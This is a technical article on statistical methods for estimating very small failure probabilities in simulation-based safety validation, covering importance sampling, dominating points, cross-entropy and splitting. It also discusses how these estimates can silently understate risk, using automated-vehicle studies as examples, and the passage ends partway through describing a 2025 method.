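# Conservative upper-bound estimators for rare failure probabilities in safety validation

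## Why very small failure probabilities are hard to estimate

Safety validation checks whether a system meets its safety requirements in the conditions it will face in use. For self-driving cars, aircraft and robots, engineers do much of this work in simulation, because real-world tests can be dangerous and mature systems fail too rarely for ordinary trials to catch the failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into three tasks: finding any input that makes the system fail, finding the most likely such input, and estimating the probability of failure. Conservative upper-bound estimators are used for the third task. They aim for an estimate no lower than the true probability, so that an error in the method makes the system look more dangerous than it is.

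Each simulation run starts from a random input X, a list of numbers that sets the conditions of the run, such as the speeds of nearby vehicles or the errors of a sensor. The tester assumes that X follows an environment distribution p. The simulator takes X and returns either fail or safe. The failure set S contains every input on which the system fails, and the failure probability is μ = P(X in S). Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, write μ as the mean of an indicator, a function that equals 1 when a run fails and 0 when it does not. Estimating μ therefore means estimating an average.

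For example, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial truck planner, the software that chooses the truck's path. They simulated a highway manoeuvre in which another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. Their X is the sequence of errors in the other vehicle's perceived position at each timestep. Their p is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero error, with a spread that grows with distance. A run fails if the two vehicles collide.

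### Naive Monte Carlo and its cost

Naive Monte Carlo draws n inputs from p and takes the share that fail as the estimate of μ. A single run contributes 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). Dividing by the squared mean gives the variance ratio:

μ(1 − μ) / μ² = (1 − μ) / μ

Suppose a system fails with probability μ, and a tester estimates μ as the fraction of n independent runs that fail. The relative error of this estimate, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean, is the square root of (1 − μ)/(nμ). A relative error of 10% therefore requires n = 100(1 − μ)/μ runs, which is very nearly 100/μ when μ is small. If μ is 10⁻⁸, or one failure in a hundred million runs, the tester needs ten billion runs and can expect about a hundred of them to fail.

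Warner and colleagues needed 26 hours and 14 minutes for 2,000 naive runs, or about 47 seconds a run. At that pace, ten billion runs would take one machine about 15,000 years. At the $1.20 an hour they give for a cloud machine, those runs would cost roughly $157 million for one scenario and one version of the software.

A relative error of 10% is still a modest requirement, since about a third of such estimates miss μ by more than 10%. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) uses a stricter one, that the estimate should miss μ by more than a fraction ε with probability at most δ. A standard inequality shows that n = (1 − μ)/(μδε²) runs are enough. With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, this is about 2,000/μ. A normal approximation would reduce the constant to about 400, but the number of runs would still grow in proportion to 1/μ.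 The number of failures is a whole number, so the estimate can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. If μ is 10⁻⁸ and the tester can do a million runs, none of these values is close to μ. With 99% probability no run fails and the estimate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times μ.

A small change that makes a system safer can lower its failure probability μ by orders of magnitude, which greatly increases the number of runs needed to estimate it. Take a system that fails whenever a single normally distributed input exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5.6 standard deviations lowers μ from about 0.00135 to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ and increases the runs needed for 10% relative error from 74,000 to more than nine billion.

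The precision of naive Monte Carlo depends on the number of failures observed. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, Bai and Lam (2023) show that the width of the usual confidence interval, relative to the estimate, is on the order of one over the square root of that number. A tester cannot choose a sufficient sample size n in advance, because it depends on the unknown failure probability μ. Bai and Lam also note that observing 30 failures does not prove that nμ is about 30, since that inference already assumes the estimate is accurate. They still defend the naive method where computing power is plentiful, because it requires no knowledge of how the system works.

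### Runs without a failure

Often the tester sees no failure at all. The textbook upper limit, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the estimate, then breaks down completely: both terms are zero, and so is the limit. A sound limit starts from the probability of the observation itself. If the failure probability is μ, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of μ at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

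(1 − μ)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − μ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small μ, ln(1 − μ) is close to −μ, and the limit is μ ≈ 3/n.

If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability μ is about 3/n, because any larger μ would produce a failure-free series less than one time in twenty. This approximation, called the rule of three, comes from the zero-failure case of the exact (Clopper-Pearson) limit, which is based on the binomial distribution and which Bai and Lam recommend as valid for every n and μ. For 99% confidence, the numerator rises to 4.6. If one run fails, the exact 95% limit is about 4.7/n.

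The 2,000 truck runs produced no collision, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.0015, or one collision in about 670 runs. This limit is correct but weak. Lowering it to 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million runs without a failure, or about 450 years at 47 seconds each. This is why the assurance company DNV, in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, warns that reports of heavy testing or of no observed failures can mislead. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance in AI agent infrastructure, gives a sensible rule for samples too small to support the claim, which is to publish the weakest upper bound the data support, however far it is from the hoped-for number.

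The truck planner does collide. Warner and colleagues also ran two search methods that learn which perception errors cause trouble. One, based on reinforcement learning, produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the other, based on a diffusion model, in 3.1% of 300. Neither percentage estimates μ, because both methods push the inputs towards danger. They do so in different ways, which is why the two figures differ thirtyfold even though the planner, scenario and noise model were the same. Lipkis and Agogino warn more generally that probabilities from an accelerated process may mislead. To estimate μ, the tester has to correct for the change in sampling.

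### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution q, chosen to produce more failures than the original distribution p, and corrects for the difference by giving each input x the weight L(x) = p(x)/q(x). An input that q produces a thousand times as often as p does gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failing runs divided by the total number of runs, n.

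This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible repetitions equals μ. Write 1[X in S] for the failure indicator, and take the mean under q:

mean of L(X) · 1[X in S] = ∫ over S of (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx

= ∫ over S of p(x) dx = μ.

The cancellation works only if q is positive wherever p is positive inside S. If q never produces a certain kind of failure, reweighting the samples cannot account for it.

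Suppose that ice covers the road in one run in a million, and that the system fails in half of the icy runs and in no others, so that μ = 5 × 10⁻⁷. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 200 million runs for a relative error of 10%. If the proposal instead puts ice in half of the runs, each icy run gets the weight 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Out of 1,000 runs, about 250 fail, and the estimate is 250 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which equals μ. The variance ratio drops from about two million to 3, so 300 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%.

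The example works so well because the tester knew that ice was the only cause of failure. Real systems may fail in several unrelated ways, and a good proposal must then account for the most likely failure in each part of S, called a dominating point. Unbiasedness does not help a tester who has missed one, because an estimator can be correct on average over many repetitions without any single estimate being accurate. Naive Monte Carlo is also unbiased, yet with a million runs and μ = 10⁻⁸ in the case above, it returned zero 99 times in 100.

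### Black-box systems

To use importance sampling, the tester must know p and be able to replace it, but needs no knowledge of S beyond the result of each run. Arief and colleagues likewise define a black box as a system whose logic is unknown or too complicated to analyse, but whose input distribution is known and can be changed. These requirements suit modern driving software. Warner and colleagues set the noise distribution themselves and connected their search methods to the truck planner by passing messages, without altering the planner.

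Whether a system counts as a black box depends partly on its size. Corso and colleagues observe that engineers can formally verify properties of a small neural network from its weights, but a network with millions or billions of parameters is generally too large for this and has to be tested as a black box, even when all its weights are known. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods that only feed in inputs and observe outputs generally scale to large systems because they need no internal model.

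Importance sampling still assumes that p is known. Warner and colleagues chose a distribution to represent an accuracy requirement rather than measuring the noise of any sensor. DNV lists the choice of operating distribution and the fidelity of the simulator among the conditions on which any statistical guarantee depends. Importance sampling in this form is also unavailable when the data come from the field and nobody can change the inputs.

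### Three meanings of "upper bound"

In safety validation, "upper bound" has at least three different meanings, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to rely on the bound.

An upper confidence limit, such as the 3/n limit, is a number computed from test data that is at least μ with a stated probability. That probability describes the procedure. If many teams tested the same system independently and each computed a 95% limit, on average at most one in twenty of those limits would fall below μ. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich et al., 2026) derives a limit of this kind from weighted samples. DNV explains that, with a chosen confidence, for example 99.9%, the true failure probability is no greater than the computed value.

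An upper-bound estimator has a mean of at least μ by construction. Suppose the tester counts every pass closer than one metre as a failure, along with the collisions. This enlarged set contains S, so its probability is at least μ, and so is the mean of any unbiased estimate of that probability. Arief and colleagues call such estimators upward biased and build their method on them. But a single estimate can still be too low. If events in the enlarged set occur once in a million runs, 2,000 naive runs will almost always show none, and the estimated upper bound will be zero.

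A proved inequality can bound the failure probability μ without sampling, so unlucky test results cannot push the bound below μ. For a standard normal input X, P(X ≥ γ) is at most exp(−γ²/2) for every γ ≥ 0. If the system fails exactly when X ≥ 5.6, this gives a bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, about fourteen times the true value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Using the bound requires knowing this failure condition, but that kind of information is not available for a black-box system.

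Warner and colleagues use the phrase in another sense, to describe their noise model. They reason that a sensor that meets the accuracy requirement makes errors no larger than those under p, so the real truck should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This cautious assumption about the inputs would bound the real failure probability only if larger perception errors never made a collision less likely. That is plausible for a cut-in, but they do not prove it.

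### Understatement and overstatement

Corso and colleagues describe a probabilistic criterion under which a system passes if its failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. Underestimates and overestimates can then lead to different wrong decisions. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁸. If the true failure probability μ is five times the threshold but the estimate is half the threshold, the system goes into service and fails at five times the acceptable rate. If μ is a fifth of the threshold but the estimate is twice the threshold, a safe system is held back. The delay costs money and may do harm if the new system would have replaced a more dangerous one.

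An upper bound that is too low is also harder to discover than one that is too high, because engineers stop testing and the next evidence may be an accident. When the bound is too high, they run more tests, tighten the method or look for the supposed failures, and any of these can reveal the error. Arief and colleagues therefore treat the upper bound on μ as more important for judging risk, and use a lower bound mainly to see how far apart the two bounds are. Still, a higher bound is not always better, since an upper bound of 1 is valid for every system and would keep all of them off the road.

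## How importance sampling works when the failure regions are known

Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate with almost any proposal, but the number of runs it needs depends heavily on the choice of proposal. A tester who knows the failure set S can choose one using large deviations theory, which studies how quickly the probabilities of extreme events shrink. When S is unknown, conservative estimators rely on the same theory, because they apply importance sampling to a larger set whose shape the tester knows.

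The perfect proposal is p restricted to S, with density p(x)/μ inside S and zero outside. Every draw from it fails and has weight μ, so a single run gives the exact answer. Testers can't use it because its density contains the unknown μ, but they can aim for a proposal whose weights inside S are nearly equal and close to μ.

### The efficiency criterion

Theorists judge a proposal by how the number of runs it needs grows as failures become rarer. They define the failure set S using a rarity parameter γ, for instance as every input whose risk score is at least γ, so that μ falls towards zero as γ rises. Arief and colleagues give an estimator an "efficiency certificate" if the number of runs it needs to reach a fixed relative accuracy grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). When μ drops from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, log(1/μ) doubles, so a number of runs proportional to log(1/μ) doubles and one proportional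 to its square quadruples, while naive Monte Carlo needs ten thousand times as many runs. In *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, Dieker and Mandjes (2003) require only that the number of runs grow more slowly than exponentially in the rarity parameter, which they call asymptotic efficiency.

The criterion comes down to a condition on a single run. Write Z for the output of one run, which is the weight L(X) if the run fails and zero if it passes. The variance ratio is then

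(mean of Z²) / μ² − 1.

The mean of Z² is at least μ², because the mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean. A proposal is efficient if it keeps the mean of Z² within a polynomial factor of μ².

### The rate function

The rate function I(x) measures how unlikely it is for the input to land near x. For a Gaussian input with mean m and covariance matrix Σ,

I(x) = ½ (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m),

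which is half the squared distance from the mean, with distance measured in standard deviations. The Gaussian density at x is proportional to exp(−I(x)). The most likely failure, written a\*, is therefore the point of S where I is smallest, and the failure probability is roughly

μ ≈ exp(−I(a\*)).

This approximation is off by a factor that grows only polynomially in I(a\*). For a standard normal input that fails at 4 or above, a\* is 4, I(a\*) is 8 and exp(−8) is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about a tenth of that. The approximation is too crude to estimate μ, but it captures the exponential part, which is enough for an efficiency proof.

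For other distributions, I(x) is the largest value of s·x − λ(s) over all vectors s, where λ(s) is the logarithm of the mean of exp(s·X). This definition is useful only if λ(s) is finite for small s. Light-tailed distributions such as the Gaussian and the exponential meet this condition, but the Pareto distribution does not, because its tail shrinks only as a power of x.

### A worked example

Let X be standard normal and let the system fail when X ≥ 4. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million runs for a relative error of 10%. Now move the mean of the proposal to the most likely failure, so that q = N(4, 1). About half of the draws fail, and a draw x has the weight

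L(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x).

The weight is exp(−8) at x = 4 and shrinks as x moves further into the failure region. No failing run can have a weight above exp(−8), so no single run can dominate the estimate.

The mean of Z² has an exact formula. For a proposal N(θ, 1) it equals exp(θ²) · P(X ≥ 4 + θ). With θ = 4 this gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 5.5 times μ². The variance ratio is 4.5, and about 450 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. The same formula gives the cost of other choices:

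| Proposal | Mean of Z² divided by μ² | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), naive Monte Carlo | 31,600 | 3.2 million |
| N(2, 1) | 54 | 5,300 |
| N(4, 1) | 5.5 | 450 |
| N(6, 1) | 33 | 3,200 |

Moving the mean too far also increases the number of runs needed. Nearly every draw from N(6, 1) fails, but most draws land where p is tiny. The few near 4, where most of the real failure probability lies, have much larger weights than the rest.

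At the previous section's threshold of 5.6, importance sampling with the mean at 5.6 needs about 640 runs instead of more than nine billion. Arief and colleagues show that its second-moment ratio grows in proportion to the threshold. The threshold grows only like the square root of log(1/μ).

### Why one shift is enough for a convex failure set

The same argument works with many inputs, provided that S is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two failing inputs contains only failing inputs. Suppose that the inputs are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. A linear change of variables brings any non-degenerate Gaussian into this form and keeps convex sets convex. The rate function is then half the squared length of x, and a\* is the point of S closest to the origin. Moving the proposal's mean to a\* gives the weight

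L(x) = exp(−I(a\*)) · exp(−a\*·(x − a\*)).

The first factor is the same for every draw. The second depends on the "overshoot" a\*·(x − a\*). Consider the plane through a\* perpendicular to the line from the origin to a\*. The overshoot is positive if x lies beyond this plane and negative if x lies on the same side as the origin.

If S is convex, it lies entirely on this plane or on its far side. If some failing point x were on the near side, the segment from a\* to x would lie in S, and points on it near a\* would be closer to the origin than a\* is. That is impossible because a\* is the point of S closest to the origin.

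The overshoot is therefore never negative on S, so every failing run has a weight of at most exp(−I(a\*)), and the mean of Z² is at most exp(−2I(a\*)). Since μ² equals exp(−2I(a\*)) up to a polynomial factor, the estimator is efficient.

### Several dominating points

A set that is not convex can have failures on the near side of the plane. Their overshoot is negative, and their weights can be exponentially larger than exp(−I(a\*)). For example, if a system fails when X is above 4 or below −4 and the proposal is still N(4, 1), a failure at −4 has weight exp(24), or about 26 billion. The variance ratio is about 10¹⁵, compared with about 16,000 for naive Monte Carlo. In practice, a tester will almost certainly never see such a draw and will get an estimate that is too low.

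The remedy is to divide S into pieces and give each its own component in the proposal. A dominating set is a smallest collection of points in S such that every failing input lies on the far side of the plane through at least one of them. Lam (2021) states in a set of slides, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Safety-Critical Systems*, that an efficient proposal has to account for all these points by using a mixture. In each run, the tester picks dominating point a_j with probability α_j and then draws the input from a Gaussian centred there. The tester computes the weight from the density of the whole mixture, whichever component produced the draw.

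The mixture caps the weights again because its density is everywhere at least α_j times the density of component j. In the piece of S assigned to a_j, the weight is therefore at most exp(−I(a_j))/α_j. No dominating point is more likely than a\*, so this bound is at most exp(−I(a\*))/α_j. In the two-sided example, an equal mixture of N(4, 1) and N(−4, 1) has a second-moment ratio of 5.5, the same as in the one-sided problem, and again needs about 450 runs.

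Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove the general result for Gaussian inputs. Their mixture has the same covariance in every component and fixed positive probabilities α_j, and it achieves an efficiency certificate under two conditions:

- The coordinates of a\* grow at most polynomially in γ.
- S contains a small corner with its tip at a\*. Formally, there are an invertible matrix B and a constant ε > 0 such that S contains every x within scaled distance ε of a\* for which all coordinates of B(x − a\*) are at least zero.

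The second condition rules out failure sets that become extremely thin near a\*. The probability of such a set could be far below exp(−I(a\*)), so an upper bound of about exp(−I(a\*)) on the weights would not limit the relative error. Both conditions hold when S is the set where a piecewise linear function is at least γ.

Each extra component leaves less probability α_j for the others, which loosens the cap on the weights. Some failure sets need infinitely many components. Suppose the system fails everywhere outside a circle centred on the mean. Each point of the circle is then a dominating point, because it does not lie on the far side of any other failing point, so no finite mixture satisfies the definition.

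Arief and colleagues extend the theorem to other light-tailed distributions. They replace the shifted mean with an exponential twist, which multiplies p by exp(s·x) and rescales the result to give a probability density. Twisting a Gaussian shifts its mean, and twisting an exponential distribution gives another exponential with a different mean. Their extension requires S to be orthogonally monotone, meaning that any input at least as extreme as a failing one in every coordinate also fails. It also requires polynomial limits on how fast the twist grows and on how thin the twisted density becomes near a\*.

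### Where the theory came from

Sadowsky and Bucklew's *On large deviations theory and asymptotically efficient Monte Carlo estimation* (1990) introduced the dominating-point approach and gave a sufficient condition for a single twisted proposal to be efficient. Sadowsky's *On Monte Carlo estimation of large deviations probabilities* (1996) unified the known special cases in one abstract framework.

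*Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) constructs problems in which the standard method, a single twist towards the most likely failure, performs provably badly. As the event becomes rarer, the variance falls more slowly than that of naive Monte Carlo in some of these problems, and in others it rises or is infinite. In all of them the rare event can happen in more than one way, and the paper's repaired estimators give explicit weight to the less likely ways. Rarer failures can therefore be too improbable to affect μ noticeably and still greatly increase the variance.

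Dieker and Mandjes settled when one twist is enough. Their condition is necessary and sufficient if the boundary of S is regular enough, and unlike Sadowsky's it does not need a convex rate function. For standardised Gaussian inputs and a shift to a\*, it has a simple geometric form: every failing input must lie at least twice the length of a\* away from the mirror-image point −a\*. Convex sets always meet this condition, and some non-convex sets do too. If the system fails above 4, a second failure region that begins at −12 leaves the single shift efficient, whereas one that begins at −11 does not. (The statement is about growth, so the second region must move outwards in the same proportion as the first.)

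If the condition fails, choosing a better twist may not help. In the symmetric two-sided problem, the best single shift is zero, which is naive Monte Carlo. Dieker and Mandjes give another example in which the best twisted proposal has the same difficulties as direct simulation.

Their analysis keeps the failure set fixed while the noise shrinks, which is equivalent to scaling the whole set outwards. Arief and colleagues drop that restriction and put conditions on the geometry of S instead. This suits safety testing better, since a software change can alter the shape of the failure set as well as its distance from normal conditions. Efficient proposals remain difficult to construct in practice, and *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) analyses estimators whose proposal is not optimal.

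### The first tests of automated vehicles

In 2016 a group at the University of Michigan applied importance sampling to automated driving and called the method "accelerated evaluation". They fitted the environment distribution p to human driving data from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a project that recorded 2,842 vehicles in Ann Arbor for more than two years.

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) studied cars that cut in front of an automated vehicle. They extracted 403,581 lane changes and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. They described each one by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision. The simulated vehicle combined adaptive cruise control with an emergency braking model based on tests of a 2011 Volvo V60.

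They used the cross-entropy method to search for a proposal instead of computing a most likely failure. The method simulates a batch of lane changes, picks out the failures, and refits the proposal to their weighted average before drawing the next batch. Each round is meant to bring the proposal closer to the perfect one, p restricted to S. For conflicts, defined as coming within about 30 feet behind the other car, the search mainly changed the distribution of the gap. For crashes, it mainly changed the time to collision, because that triggers the emergency brake.

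The reported speed-up of 2,000 to 20,000 is a ratio of miles, and much of it comes from leaving out the uneventful driving between lane changes. For conflicts, the accelerated method took 364 simulations and the naive method 5,900, so importance sampling itself reduced the number of simulations by a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 arose because a simulated lane change covers less than a tenth of a mile, while a real driver meets a closing lane change only every 7.6 miles. The 364 simulations exclude the search for the proposal distribution, which used at least 1,000 more. The gain was larger for crashes, which are rarer, with 4,020 simulated miles replacing 47 million. If the crash simulations were about as long as those for conflicts, importance sampling accounts for a factor of roughly 70.

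No efficiency theorem covers this design. Zhao and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to the inverse of the gap but drew it from an exponential proposal, whose tail is much thinner. The weights stay bounded only because the model excludes gaps below 10 centimetres. Their main evidence is that the accelerated and naive estimates converged to the same conflict and crash rates.

The second study, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016), is much closer to the theory. It simulates an automated car following a human driver. At each step, the lead car's acceleration depends linearly on its previous acceleration and speed, plus Gaussian noise, and the follower's controller is also linear. The gap at each step is therefore a linear function of the noise so far. The noise sequences that cause a crash at that step form a convex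 set, and the most likely one can be found by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

But a crash can happen at any of up to 119 steps, and the union of these convex sets is generally not convex. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate shift for each possible crash time, picked one at random for each run, and weighted the run using the full mixture. This is the mixture design described above, with one component for each convex piece of the failure set.

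Each simulation series ran until the half-width of an 80% confidence interval fell to 20% of the estimate. Estimating the crash rate took 3,840 accelerated runs, compared with 430 million naive ones, a factor of 112,000. For conflicts, which are far more common, the factor was 328. These factors compare numbers of runs, so they measure the gain from importance sampling more directly than the mileage ratios for lane changes do. They are still best read as orders of magnitude, because the paper's formula calculates the half-width from the spread of the running estimates rather than the usual standard error.

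For comparison, the group tried a proposal that drew the noise uniformly from a wide range. After a million runs, the estimate had not converged. The lead car's acceleration swung up and down, but the swings largely cancelled and crashes stayed rare. In crashes under the shifted proposal, the lead car often sped up first, the follower accelerated to close the gap, and the lead car then braked hard while the follower was going too fast. Zhao and colleagues point out that the standard Euro NCAP tests don't include this manoeuvre.

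Writing the follower's controller as a set of linear equations made it possible to find the most likely crash at every step. With a learned driving policy, the gap is no longer a linear function of the noise. The crashes at a single step can then form several separate regions, each with its own dominating point, and solving one quadratic program per step no longer finds all of these points.

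## How an estimate can be far too low without showing it

A proposal that misses a dominating point can have a very large variance without producing erratic estimates or error bars that fail to shrink. Arief and colleagues prove that, in the case they analyse, repeated estimates agree closely with one another and have small estimated errors, yet all of them can be far below μ.

### The under-estimation theorem

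Let X be standard normal, and let the system fail when X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. The proposal is N(γ, 1), which covers only the upper region. If the number of runs n grows no faster than a polynomial in γ, the theorem has three parts:

- The variance ratio grows exponentially in γ, so the estimator has no efficiency certificate.
- The estimate is almost always close to P(X ≥ γ), the probability of the covered region alone. The chance that it misses this value by more than a fraction ε is at most of order γ/(nε²).
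- The variance ratio that the tester computes from the sample is almost always at most of order γ, just as it would be for an efficient proposal.

This happens because the probability that a draw from N(γ, 1) lands in the lower region shrinks exponentially in γ. A polynomial number of runs will almost certainly contain no such draw, so they give an efficient estimate of only P(X ≥ γ).

When γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the system fails if X is at least 4 or at most −3. The upper region has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower region 1.35 × 10⁻³, so μ is about 1.38 × 10⁻³. The lower region accounts for 98% of this probability, but a tester who has found only the failures above 4 draws from the proposal N(4, 1). A draw from this proposal has probability 1.3 × 10⁻¹² of landing at or below −3, which is seven standard deviations below the mean. The weight of such a draw, exp(8 − 4x), would be at least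 exp(20), or 4.9 × 10⁸.

The estimator is still unbiased. Draws in the lower region have an average weight of about 10⁹, and multiplying this by the probability of such a draw, 1.3 × 10⁻¹², recovers the missing 1.35 × 10⁻³. But in a series of a million runs, a single such draw would push the estimate to at least 485, although a probability cannot exceed 1. About one series in 780,000 would contain one. The others give roughly 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 44 times too low.

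| Runs | Typical estimate | Reported relative error | Chance of any draw in the lower region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 million | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 million | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

More runs make the tester more confident in an estimate that is far too low. With 10,000 runs, the textbook 95% upper limit is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, still 42 times smaller than μ. Naive Monte Carlo would have done much better, since 10,000 draws from p would produce about 14 failures and an estimate of roughly the right size.

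### Why the usual diagnostics miss it

Suppose a second system fails only when X is at least 4. If the tester uses the same proposal and random draws for both systems, every run has the same result unless a draw lands at −3 or below. Any check computed from the runs therefore has the same outcome for both systems, except with the tiny probabilities in the last column of the table. These checks include the sample variance, the largest weight, the agreement between repeated series, and the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread and is about 1,800 out of 10,000 for both systems. Yet the estimate is right for the second system and 44 times too low for the first.

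One standard check does give a warning. The weights of all runs, including those that pass, have an expected value of 1, but under N(4, 1) their sample average is usually well below that. The average is just as low for the second system, whose estimate is correct, so the warning doesn't show that an estimate is wrong.

The usual formula for the relative error of an average of non-negative numbers also can never give more than 100%, whatever the sample contains. The true relative error of the 10,000-run estimate is about two million per cent, because the variance ratio is 3.9 × 10¹².

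In one dimension, a tester can see that −3 is closer to zero than 4 is and put a component there. In a simulator with hundreds of inputs, the tester relies on a search to find the failure regions. Two widely used general-purpose methods can both lose a region during the search.

### The cross-entropy method

Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose their lane-change proposal, and Corso and colleagues describe its use on aircraft collision avoidance systems. The method needs a risk score g(x) that reaches γ exactly when the system fails. The tester picks a family of proposals, such as all Gaussians with a given spread, and looks for the member q closest to the perfect proposal in Kullback-Leibler divergence. This means maximising the average of log q(X) over failing inputs drawn from p.

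Failing inputs are too rare to sample directly, so the method approaches them through a series of rising thresholds:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, starting with p, and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold at the score that the top 10% of the batch reach, or at γ if that is lower.
3. Refit the proposal to these top inputs, using their weights. For a Gaussian with a fixed spread, the new mean is their weighted average.
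4. Repeat until the threshold reaches γ. Then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate.

Suppose we apply this to the system that fails above 4 or below −3, and the score equals X above −3 but jumps to 4 at −3 and below, as it might if a sensor cut out. In a first batch of 1,000 draws from p, the threshold is about 1.3. The hundred or so draws that reach it are nearly all on the upper side and average about 1.7. The next proposal is N(1.7, 1), which reaches the lower region about once in a million draws. Two more refits move the mean to about 4.2, and the final estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

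The first batch will often contain a failure or two from the lower region, since the expected number is 1.35. The estimate is still too low, because a single Gaussian has only one mean and the refit averages those failures with about a hundred harmless draws on the other side. A tester who kept the first batch would still see the failures near −3. If the lower region had a probability of 10⁻⁶, the batch would usually contain no failures from it.

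Arief and colleagues say the method is efficient only if the family can represent every dominating point and the fitted parameters converge. In one of their tests, a version with a single Gaussian gave an estimate of about half the true value. A mixture of two Gaussians could represent both regions in the example, but the refit can place a component in the lower region only if some draws have landed there.

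The standard method also wastes most of the draws in each batch. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) describes an improved version that replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that every draw contributes to the refit. The curve steepens each round until it is close to the failure indicator. But the stopping rule still depends on weights computed from the draws themselves, so a region that no draw has reached has no effect on when the method stops.

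### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, uses no proposal distribution. It writes μ as a product of conditional probabilities at rising thresholds γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ:

μ = P(g(X) ≥ γ₁) · P(g(X) ≥ γ₂ | g(X) ≥ γ₁) · … · P(g(X) ≥ γ | g(X) ≥ γ_{K−1})

If each factor is 10%, a μ of 10⁻⁸ takes eight factors, and a thousand samples are enough to estimate each one reasonably well. The difficulty is to sample from p under the condition that the score has already passed a threshold. The method does this by copying and moving inputs:

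1. Draw a batch from p and set γ₁ at the score that the top 10% reach.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until the batch is full again.
3. Move each copy with a Markov chain. Propose a small random change, reject it if the new score is below γ₁, and otherwise accept it with a probability that depends on how likely the new input is under p compared with the old one. Repeat this many times.
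4. Set the next threshold from the moved batch, continue until the threshold reaches γ, and multiply the factors.

After enough moves, the copies should be spread over the whole set above the threshold in proportion to p. But the small changes that make the chain efficient within one region cannot carry an input across a wide gap of low scores, so the chain will not correct the balance between two regions separated by such a gap. If one of them has no survivors, the chain will not find it again.

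In the example with the sudden jump at −3, the first 1,000 draws have a 26% chance of missing the lower region. An input could then reach that region only by going from above 1.3 to below −3 in a single move, and the estimate again ends up near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If at least one draw lands in the lower region, splitting does better than cross-entropy with a single Gaussian, because copies of that draw stay near it and make up a growing share of the batch as rising thresholds remove inputs on the upper side. If the lower region had probability 10⁻⁶, though, the first batch would miss it 99.9% of the time, even if the region held nearly all of μ.

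Arief and colleagues cite proofs that the splitting estimator is unbiased and approximately normal for large samples, and that it is almost optimal if the tester can sample directly from each conditional distribution. In practice the tester has to use Markov chains, and the variance then depends on how well they mix. Arief and colleagues knew of no efficiency proof that covers the thresholds and the chains together.

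### A repair from 2025

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) aims to make the improved cross-entropy method less likely to lose failure regions. Both the standard and "safe" versions sample an input's direction and distance from the origin. In the standard version, the distance distribution has a thin tail, so the early rounds rarely produce extreme inputs. The safe version mixes in a heavy-tailed distribution of distances. Every distance in the first round comes from this heavy-tailed distribution, and its share then falls towards zero as the method closes in on the failures. The safe version also starts with 20 mixture components and deletes those that the refits make redundant, so the tester doesn't have to guess the number of regions.

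One of their tests has two inputs and three failure regions, and the third becomes easier to miss as a threshold z rises. They ran each method 50 times with 1,000 samples per round and compared the average with the result of 10⁸ naive runs. The standard method had three components.

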